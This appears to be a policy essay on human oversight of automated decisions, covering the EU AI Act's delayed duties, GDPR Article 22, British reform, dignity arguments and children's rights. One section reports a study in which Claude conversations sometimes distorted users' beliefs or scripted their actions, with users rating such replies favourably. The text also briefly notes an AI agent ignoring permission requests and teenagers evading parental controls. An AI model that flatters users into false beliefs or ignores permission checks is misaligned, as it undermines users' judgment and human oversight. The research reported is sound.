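As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

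The lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance required, and the lawmakers thought that keeping the original date didn't justify the cost.

The delay gives companies more time to release systems that the Act will mostly exempt. Systems already on the market when its duties begin have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes critics who warn that some of the riskiest systems might therefore escape for good. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring system that goes on sale before December 2027 and stays outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament,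 called the provision "a loophole" and said it encouraged companies to release risky products early, since those carry the most obligations.

The final text confirms the main point these critics made in April. It clarifies that the exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design with no new obligations.

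According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers included the exemption to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt, and avoid sudden disruption for organisations that already depended on a system. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed, so a national exam board couldn't keep using an old essay-scoring engine indefinitely without complying.

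This is a good reason not to make a hospital switch off software it has used for years, but a much weaker reason to let a vendor sell new copies of a 2027 hiring tool in 2031. How many systems stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often, and a vendor that never updates its product may lose its customers, so indefinite exemptions could be rare. But vendors would have an incentive to describe each update as minor.

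### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Lawmakers adopted these rules out of concern for dignity as well as accuracy.

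Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the decision, it doesn't apply, however much that person relied on the software. European data-protection authorities have long held that token involvement isn't enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Baum and Laux note that many readers take Article 22 to require a human in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a different kind of involvement. An organisation can satisfy one without the other. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans automatically and a skilled supervisor can reverse any refusal the same day. That could be good oversight under Article 14, but each refusal the supervisor never looks at is still solely automated, so Article 22 applies to it.

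The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023, with its ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

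The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low enough. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

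The ruling prevents two companies from splitting a decision so that neither seems to have automated it. But it sets no threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 95% of low scorers is probably covered, while one that treats the score as one factor among many may not be. An agency can't always tell how a lender uses its scores.

Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed an omnibus law, separate from the one on AI, which the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It would clarify that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

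Member states seemed to share some of these doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from an early compromise text by the Council, where their governments negotiate. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published the next day. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

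### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

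This puts into the statute what regulators had already read into the old wording. The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, asks for active reviewers who weigh the system's recommendation against all the available data and other relevant factors, and who have the authority and competence to go against it. These requirements are close to causal power and epistemic access, so the British test comes closer to measuring effectiveness than the word "solely" does.

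But less now depends on passing the test. Under the old rules, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. Now it can generally go ahead unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain now defines human involvement more clearly, but organisations can more often leave it out until someone complains.

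### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for a €5,000 loan. A credit agency sends the bank a low score, and the bank's software recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the score and the recommendation, but not how the agency calculated the score, and confirms the refusal within ten seconds. The officer is in the loop because the bank can't send the refusal until the officer confirms it.

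This oversight is ineffective by Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The officer may have the power to overrule the software, and may be alert and well-meaning, but doesn't know enough to tell a bad score from a good one. Gaube and colleagues would also ask whether anyone at the bank examines refusals in bulk, since the officer would never notice an error affecting everyone in one postcode from their own cases.

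The AI Act would impose duties on the two companies rather than assess this particular refusal. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk scoring system would have to enable the officer to interpret a score and disregard it, and the bank would have to choose a competent officer and give them the authority to do both. The bank would also have to tell the applicant that it uses the system. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a summary of the Act, explains that the bank would need to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

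The bank meets its duty to monitor the system if it complies with the governance rules of EU financial-services law. If the officer was trained and could have opened a full explanation of the score but didn't, both companies might have complied. If the system was on the market before the deadline and its design hasn't changed significantly, these duties may never apply.

The applicant has a claim today under the GDPR. The bank would argue that a person made the decision, but a court might well reject a ten-second click as a token gesture. Even if the court accepted the bank's argument, the applicant could bring a claim against the agency. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions to justify it.

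If the same thing happened in Britain, the click would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The refusal could still be lawful, but the bank would have to tell the applicant about it, hear her objections and have a person review the case if she asked. She would have less chance of holding the credit agency to account, because British courts may consider EU court rulings made since Brexit but don't have to follow them.

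Suppose the bank replaces the officer with the skilled supervisor who can reverse any automatic refusal the same day. The supervisor has the agency's full explanation of each score and spends the time on borderline cases. This is better oversight by Sterz and colleagues' conditions, and probably under Article 14. But if the supervisor never opens this woman's file, no person has taken part in her refusal. She could still ask for someone to read her file under either country's data-protection law.

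## How oversight is meant to protect agency, dignity and human rights

Many statements of AI principles call for human oversight to protect people's agency, dignity and rights as well as to keep decisions accurate. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan and the supervisor never opens her file, these principles imply that she has lost more than a chance, perhaps a small one, that someone would catch a mistake.

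### Whose agency

Human agency is a person's capacity to form their own judgment and act on it. When a bank lets a loan officer overrule a credit score, it protects the agency of the officer, who both oversees and uses the software. The officer's power gives the applicant, who is the person affected by the decision, no new way to act on her own judgment.

Advice on oversight often fails to distinguish the people who make decisions from the people those decisions affect. Masaar, an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, recommends that subject-matter experts make the final decisions so that AI systems respect human autonomy. It also wants designers to acknowledge that people can "author their lives". Both recommendations are reasonable, but they concern different people, such as the expert who makes the final decision on a loan and the applicant whose life it affects.

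### The agency argument

The argument that oversight protects agency has three premises:

1. People should direct the decisions that shape their lives.
2. Automation can take that direction away from them.
3. A person with power over the system gives it back.

People should clearly direct some decisions, such as whom to marry. But hardly anyone thinks claimants should decide their own benefit claims, since nearly all of them would approve them. When an institution decides, the first premise can only mean that people should have a say, for instance by supplying facts or raising objections.

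In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that participating in a decision is valuable enough in itself to support a right to have a human make it. Huq considers the right to counsel in American criminal trials, where the law seems to value participation for its own sake. Because most defendants exercise this right by having a lawyer act for them, Huq concludes that it protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. That may be so, but choosing a lawyer is still a way for defendants to direct their case, whereas benefit claimants rarely choose the official who reads their file.

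Claimants didn't direct the clerk who used to decide their cases, so replacing the clerk with software mainly removes the clerk's discretion. Claimants lose something only if the clerk would have listened to them. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) grants that human officials also treat people as numbers when they work from data, but points out that a fully automated decision usually takes in no further information about the person or their situation.

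Huq replies that people are involved in machine decisions too, because they choose the data, the features and the outcome to predict. On this view, human and machine decisions differ mostly in when people take part. This is correct, but the timing matters a great deal to a claimant, because an engineer who left out a relevant fact two years ago won't be there to hear about it.

The third premise is the weakest. A housing officer might be able to override any result, understand the software and have plenty of time for each file, while applicants can't contact the officer or add anything to their files. This could meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Applicants may well benefit from it, much as passengers benefit from a good pilot, but the officer is the one in control. They have no more control than they had before, even though the argument starts from the claim that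 people should direct their own lives.

The argument works only if the overseer is also open to what the affected person has to say. But then much of the benefit comes from the applicant's ability to reach someone, and some of it doesn't require an overseer. A website that shows applicants the income figure it used and lets them correct it and get a new result gives them some influence with nobody in or on the loop. However, this works only for the facts its designers thought to include, while a person can listen to something unexpected.

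### Dignity

The dignity argument usually rests on a person's claim not to be treated merely as a case to be processed, and it doesn't depend on giving that person control. It draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. Huq cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on human dignity to overturn a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court objected to treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

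*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* concedes that nobody had yet worked out how to assess AI systems for violations of dignity. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a more usable standard, under which a decision-maker must rule out the possibility that a person is an exception before applying a data-derived rule to them. The more harm the decision could do, the more carefully the decision-maker must check. The person has a right to "respectful deliberation" that weighs their own circumstances along with everything else, but not to a favorable decision.

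Software might flag a claimant as uncooperative because people who miss three appointments usually are. If she missed them because she was in hospital, a decision-maker who respects her dignity would try to find that out. Software could ask her why she missed them, so respecting her dignity doesn't always require a person, though it probably does when the form doesn't list her reason.

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for a genuine human in the loop for all consequential decisions about people's rights and well-being. It says organisations shouldn't leave decisions about credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice or access to essential services entirely to automated systems.

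Huq objects that these arguments assume people treat each other with more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may judge someone in a few minutes, talk openly about their failings, and dislike them for bad reasons or for none. Huq thinks many people might keep more of their dignity by dealing with an impersonal machine.

This is a fair description of some offices, and a person claiming support for an embarrassing illness may well prefer a web form. But others will want to explain themselves to someone. Giving people a choice is one way to respect both preferences. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer written before the Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty, proposed a right to choose contact with a human instead of a robot unless legitimate competing grounds override it. It also proposed that governments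 reserve a task for humans if having a machine do it would risk violating human dignity.

### The case for a right to a human decision

European law has long contained a version of this right. Its best-known form is Article 22 of the GDPR, sometimes called the Kafka provision (*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). Meg Leta Jones, an American scholar of technology law, traced the right's history in *The right to a human in the loop* (2017). She found that European lawmakers meant it to protect the dignity of the people whose data computers process, while American law tended to promote full automation as fair and objective. This history helps explain why the demand sounds natural in Europe, but it can't by itself justify the right.

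In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court held that judges may not treat an algorithm's risk score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge in the loop.

The defenders' most persuasive argument is that software can make mistakes about people that only someone who investigates will discover. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

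Shany (2023) uses the right to a human decision to examine how proposed human rights win acceptance. Advocates of earlier rights have offered moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and evidence of broad political support. These criteria describe what has worked, so a proposed right could meet them all and still be a bad idea.

### Huq's objection

Huq argues that people like Taylor need better machines more than a right to a human decision. His argument is about governments, mainly the decisions they make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. In these areas, he says, a well-designed tool often makes fewer errors than the officials it replaces. A human reviewer will correct some of the tool's errors but also introduce new ones, and the total number of errors may rise.

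Huq gives the example of US federal courts, where judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm on paper. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq acknowledges that a disparity doesn't prove that either system was flawed, but thinks the racial gap between similar defendants is hard to justify.

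Reviewing only refusals has drawbacks too, although it seems to avoid this problem by giving people like Taylor a second chance and leaving everyone else alone. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to predict who appeals. Some people who don't qualify will persuade a reviewer to approve them, and the money they receive could have gone to someone in need. Human review may also be pointless when the law fixes in advance which facts count, because the reviewer can't consider anything else. Reviewing individual cases also takes time away from repairing the system that produced the errors.

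He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. It adds that the public may eventually demand that governments use AI to make decisions.

Huq's proposal would not use machines where no measurable quantity tracks what matters, or where a decision calls for ethical judgment. These exceptions could cover many decisions. For example, a benefit office deciding whether someone had good reason to leave a job is partly making a moral judgment, so Huq and the defenders of human decisions may disagree less about welfare decisions than they seem to.

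In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the general argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines would be an improvement. They say it overlooks much of the complexity of both human and machine decisions, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good answer to someone who compares only error rates, but it is less effective against Huq, who already excludes machines from moral judgments and objects that real officials often judge badly.

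A more practical reply is that individual complaints can reveal that a system needs repair. In Massachusetts, a teacher noticed wrong scores on a few essays, and the error turned out to affect about 1,400. Huq allows that individual review might help diagnose such problems alongside audits, but this seems to understate its value, because the state apparently had not found the error through its own sample. Taylor's case also shows that human review can help even where the law fixes which facts count, since the recorded facts may be false.

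*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to the system-wide rules that recent American proposals favoured. This right and a well-calibrated system would help each other if there is money for both. If there isn't, Huq's warning about resources still applies.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the main reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. Adam-Prassl still wants the law to foster human agency, by involving people before, after and above the loop in framing and contesting automated decisions. This keeps the aim of the agency argument but drops the assumption that a person at the point of decision will achieve it.

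### What the international texts ask for

In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It calls on governments to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to people or existing legal entities. Human oversight, as the Recommendation defines it, includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals. People may hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, but the choice to do so must remain theirs. A benefit office could therefore automate its payments and still follow the Recommendation. As a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

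The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its non-binding AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, organisations should respect dignity and individual autonomy and put in place safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight", which the 2019 version called a capacity for human determination. The 2024 revision added that these safeguards should address misuse, intentional or not. Separate provisions cover overriding or shutting down a harmful system and giving people enough information to challenge its output, but the principles don't include a right to have a person make the decision.

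The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, went further by opening a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius. Article 7 of its Framework Convention covers human dignity and individual autonomy. Article 8 requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks, and later articles cover remedies and procedural safeguards. The treaty leaves governments far more discretion than the 2021 primer's proposals would have, and it contains no general right to choose a human over a machine.

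The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. Even if four more signatories had ratified in October, the treaty could not have taken effect before 2027.

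Signatories also differ in how they would apply the treaty to companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private actors. The EU will do so through the AI Act, whose oversight duties have not yet taken effect.

### Explanation, appeal and remedy

These texts include several other protections alongside oversight, and product principles often fail to distinguish between them. An overseer can act before anyone complains. An explanation gives a person the reasons for a decision that went against them but doesn't change it. An appeal requires someone to reconsider the decision, and a remedy repairs the harm it caused.

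In Taylor's case, an overseer might have spotted the bad record before the refusal went out. She would have learned about the record from an explanation, and an appeal would have let her prove it was wrong. A remedy would have given her the housing assistance and perhaps compensation for the delay.

An organisation can provide oversight, explanations or appeals without providing the other two. A careful overseer may work in secret, and a full explanation is of limited use to someone who has no way to challenge the decision. Someone who hears appeals is on the loop but sees only the cases people bring to them, so appeals are a poor substitute for oversight of the other cases.

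### A refusal nobody reads and an instant payment

Nevada's planned system for unemployment benefit appeals shows how some of these protections can be provided without others. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), which quotes the journalist Todd Feathers, a generative AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. At least one of the referees who rule on these appeals would review each recommendation and sign or revise it. The system was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

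If a referee in a system like this signs a refusal without reading the file, the referee is still in the loop. The claimant had some say because she spoke at the hearing, but nobody with the power to decide considered what she said. This may be worse for her dignity than an openly automated refusal, because the signature gives her the false impression that a person weighed her case. She might decide not to pursue it further as a result.

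The plan also makes disagreement more trouble than agreement. When a referee revises a recommendation, the state agency investigates the discrepancy, whereas signing it requires nothing further. The investigations could help the agency improve the tool. Five minutes may be enough to check a clear draft in a simple case, but a referee with only that long per case has an obvious reason to sign.

Suppose software grants a housing benefit within seconds, with no person in the loop for the payment, and anyone unhappy with the amount can have an official reconsider it within two days. *Personal Data as a Human Right* would presumably object, since access to housing is consequential. But few people would feel demeaned by getting their rent money promptly, and they could lose their home while waiting three weeks for an official's signature.

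This arrangement serves the claimant's agency and dignity better than the refusal that nobody read, provided the appeal works. She needs an explanation of how the software reached the amount, or she may not realise it's too low. Huq's worry about who appeals also applies, so the office would need to check some payments that nobody has complained about. It should also check for overpayments, since a claimant who has already spent the money may later have to pay it back.

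### When the user hands over the choice

When a person asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, they are both the person affected and, in practice, the only overseer. No institution is making a decision, no official oversees the answer, and there is nowhere to appeal. If the chatbot drafts a break-up message, the user is in the loop because they must send it themselves. The agency argument suggests that this control should be enough oversight.

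In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for situational disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

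The definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to someone on a particular occasion, so a person can keep the capacity for judgment and still be disempowered. In one of the paper's examples, a busy person who values a forest asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it, and the comment fails to express their view. Losing a skill is different. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered than before. Deference is not always a problem either, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

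A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, conversations in which the user handed moral judgments to the AI, and conversations in which the user handed over actions that depend on their values. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations.

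Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were less common but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

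The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

When users delegated actions to the AI, it most often wrote complete scripts for them, usually for personal relationships. Some users asked what to say, sent the AI's words unchanged and came back for the next line. One group of conversations included romantic messages to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

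Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in a smaller number of conversations. In about one in 5,600 user conversations, someone appeared to act against their own values, typically by sending an AI-drafted message they then regretted. Some wrote "it wasn't me". In about one in 2,100, someone appeared to adopt a distorted belief, and most of these users kept believing it. The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgments, but could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

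These figures are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could mean confusing a moderate case with a severe one. This agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy on something as rare as one conversation in 1,300, where even a few false alarms per thousand would outnumber the real cases. But the study probably missed some actual harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. Other chatbots could have quite different rates.

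Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period. The increase might reflect changes in the models, in who gave ratings, or in users' willingness to confide, but the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

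Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Approval stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and fell well below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. A company that relied on immediate ratings could therefore train its model towards behaviour that some users later regret.

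The researchers tested one of the models that score possible answers during training, using 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This result is less worrying than the users' ratings, but it means this part of training did little to prevent the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues cite this study as evidence that exchanges people find helpful can weaken the independence and scepticism they need to oversee an AI system. The study measured single conversations, so it can't show that anyone's judgment declined over time. But it suggests that a user's approval is poor evidence that they are exercising their own judgment.

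An extra "Are you sure?" prompt before sending would probably do little for these users, who had already chosen to send the message. The study's rating scale suggests a better approach. Conversations are rated lowest risk when the AI helps people clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. For example, a chatbot could ask what someone wants from a relationship before drafting a message to end it. If someone is in immediate danger, though, Sharma and colleagues would put safety first, because reflecting on values could delay the help that person needs.

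## Children's rights and the adult in the loop

Products for children often rely on an adult in the loop, such as a parent, guardian or teacher, to oversee the AI for the child. An adult who asks a chatbot for advice can try to oversee it themselves by doubting the answer, checking it elsewhere or closing the app, but a six-year-old may not know that the chatbot can be wrong, or even that it isn't a person. Common Sense Media similarly calls for keeping adults in particular in the loop.

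Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a parent has plenty of causal power, because they can take the tablet away, but much less epistemic access, because they usually weren't there during the conversation. They can read it afterward to find out what the chatbot said, but they will also see everything the child said. An engineer can test a credit-scoring system without reading anyone's private writing, but a parent can't check the chatbot that way, so closer oversight of the chatbot tends to mean closer surveillance of the child.

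### What the Convention protects

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) covers everyone under 18. Nearly every country has ratified it, but as of 2025 the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had not. Four of its articles bear directly on oversight:

- Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions that affect children.
- Article 5 protects parents' role in guiding their children, in a way that fits the children's "evolving capacities".
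- Article 12 gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them, and to have adults take those views seriously.
- Article 16 gives children a right to privacy.

ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) uses "evolving capacities" to mean, roughly, that children gradually become mature enough to exercise their rights without adults. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, signed the statement with several other UN bodies.

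In *General comment No. 25* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explained how the Convention applies to digital products, including AI. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries. The comment addresses governments, so it affects companies mainly through national law. The Committee wants governments to require companies to assess how their products affect children's rights and to publish the results.

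The Committee asks for an assessment of the child's best interests that fits the context and considers all the child's rights, including access to information and protection from harm. A company therefore can't assume that the most restrictive setting is the best one. The Committee also wants companies to listen to children when developing products.

It adds that children's capacities develop unevenly across skills. A 12-year-old may spot a scam email but still believe a chatbot's affection is real, so a single setting for everyone under 13 will be wrong for many of them.

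The Committee goes into most detail on privacy. It says digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without the child's knowledge or, for very young children, the parent's. Commercial, educational and care settings must provide a right to object to it. Parents' own monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. The Committee warns that careless use of tracking software can stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up something sensitive.

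The UN documents differ on who can consent to the use of a child's data. In 2021 the Committee said that consent could come from the child or the parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. The ITU statement, which the Committee signed four years later, calls for informed consent from parents or caregivers and mentions no exception for older children. The omission may just be loose drafting. But a product team that followed the statement literally would need a parent's permission before a 17-year-old could ask about contraception, if answering meant processing her data.

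### Four jobs for an adult

The phrase "adult in the loop" can refer to at least four jobs. Baum and Laux's test is to consider what happens if the person does nothing, and the results differ across these jobs.

| The adult's job | If the adult does nothing | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper who approves the child's use | The child can't start | In the loop for access only |
| Monitor who reads the child's activity | The conversation continues | On the loop |
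| Recipient of alerts | The conversation continues | On the loop for what the software flags |
| Teacher who reviews an output first | The pupil receives nothing | In the loop for each output |

UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* describes a plan Google announced in 2025 to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 with parental permission. A parent gives permission once, and the chatbot may then answer thousands of questions. A parent who can also set limits and revise them has anticipatory oversight of those answers. Without those controls, the company can truthfully say that a parent approved the child's use even though no adult controls what the chatbot says.

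An adult monitoring a child's conversation with an AI can intervene as it happens only by sitting next to the child. A parent who reads the history at night is reviewing it after the fact, since the child has already seen the answers. Few parents could keep this up for a talkative teenager.

Alerts take less of a parent's time and reveal less of the child's life. But the parent relies on software to decide what deserves attention, so when no alert comes, either nothing is wrong or the software missed something. An alert that comes too late to change the chatbot's reply can still come early enough to help the child.

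The teacher has the firmest control, provided the software really does hold the output back.

A child may also be able to avoid the adult's oversight. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) describes a mother who tried OpenAI's new parental controls with her 15-year-old son and found them easy to bypass by opening a new account and giving an older age. Parental controls do not put the parent in the loop if the child can bypass them, just as a permission request does not put the user in the loop if an AI agent can ignore it.

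### What current guidance asks of developers

The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, published in 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies. The first is to ensure "regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance", which concerns supervision of AI by institutions more than by parents. The others cover safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, responsible practice, children's best interests and development, inclusion, skills, and a supportive environment. None of the ten headings mentions agency, though the ones on development and skills come close. The new version also covers AI companions, chatbots that children use for company.

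UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* (2026) is shorter and gives agency more prominence. Its five principles are developmental appropriateness, privacy by default, genuine transparency, inclusion, and agency and empowerment. Under the last, AI should help children learn how to think, support their creativity without replacing it, and encourage healthy independence over emotional dependency. A homework tool might follow this principle by asking for the pupil's own attempt before offering help.

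Human oversight is not one of the five principles, although UNICEF lists it among the principles for its own use of AI from 2025 to 2030. The nearest equivalent for developers is under governance, where UNICEF asks for continued monitoring after launch and a named person or body with the authority to stop a product's deployment. That puts the overseer inside the company. UNICEF calls parental controls necessary, but says that relying only on filters, age checks and parental controls treats children as an afterthought.

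Under the privacy principle, companies should give "parents and children real visibility and control". This works well when parents and children want the same thing, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do when a teenager wants to hide a conversation that a parent wants to read.

5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, sets nine criteria in its more detailed *Children & AI Design Code* (2025). An AI system that affects children must be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, and must provide redress and uphold children's rights. The code is voluntary. 5Rights makes no allowance for small companies, and says a company unable to meet the code should keep its product away from children or not build it.

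Several of the criteria involve oversight. A system counts as reliable only if people can take control when necessary. Redress includes a human contact who is easy to reach, and accountability requires an unbroken chain of human and organisational responsibility. Agency appears under children's rights, as one of the things a child needs to develop fully as an individual.

The code uses "human-in-the-loop" loosely. In one place the term means human oversight at every stage of a system's life, and in another it appears alongside kill switches and other overrides. Baum and Laux would call much of the oversight that 5Rights Foundation describes "on-the-loop."

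One of its invented examples is a leisure centre that wants AI to decide when the next swimmer may go down a waterslide. Lifeguards would watch for the first 15 minutes after opening, authorise the switch to AI, and check again every three hours. They could override the system at any time. They would therefore be in the loop for the switch and on the loop afterwards.

5Rights considers this plan proportionate at first glance, but objects that the centre has tested the system only in winter, when the slides are quieter, and has no plan to train staff. This assessment seems a little generous, because the centre wants to use the system to spend less on lifeguards, and an override is of little use unless a lifeguard is close enough to see a child in trouble. But the example sensibly makes staff, whom the centre can train, responsible for the override, rather than parents at the poolside.

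### Safety against privacy and independence

The case for monitoring is serious. After 16-year-old Adam Raine took his own life in 2025, his father found that Adam had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, according to 5Rights Foundation's submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025). An alert might have given his family a chance to help.

5Rights Foundation points out that a 15-year-old may be at far greater risk than a five-year-old in many situations, because teenagers use more services with less supervision. Children's claim to privacy also grows with age, so monitoring may be hardest to justify at the ages when it would uncover the most problems.

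In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Jun Zhao, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that relying too heavily on protection can reduce children's autonomy and participation. Designers can hold children back by underestimating their capacity to make choices, or overlook their vulnerability by overestimating that capacity.

*Designing for children's autonomy in the age of AI (Part I)*, by Oxford CCAI, a research group at the same university, raises a similar concern. It divides autonomy into thinking critically, acting on one's own judgement and managing one's own emotions. The group says current safety strategies often rely on tracking or adult supervision, sometimes without helping children learn to cope online themselves. It also gives parental control apps as an example of a threat to children's privacy.

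This is plausible, since a child who expects a parent to catch every bad answer gets little practice at catching them. But neither piece measures how monitoring affects children over time, so the size of the harm is unclear.

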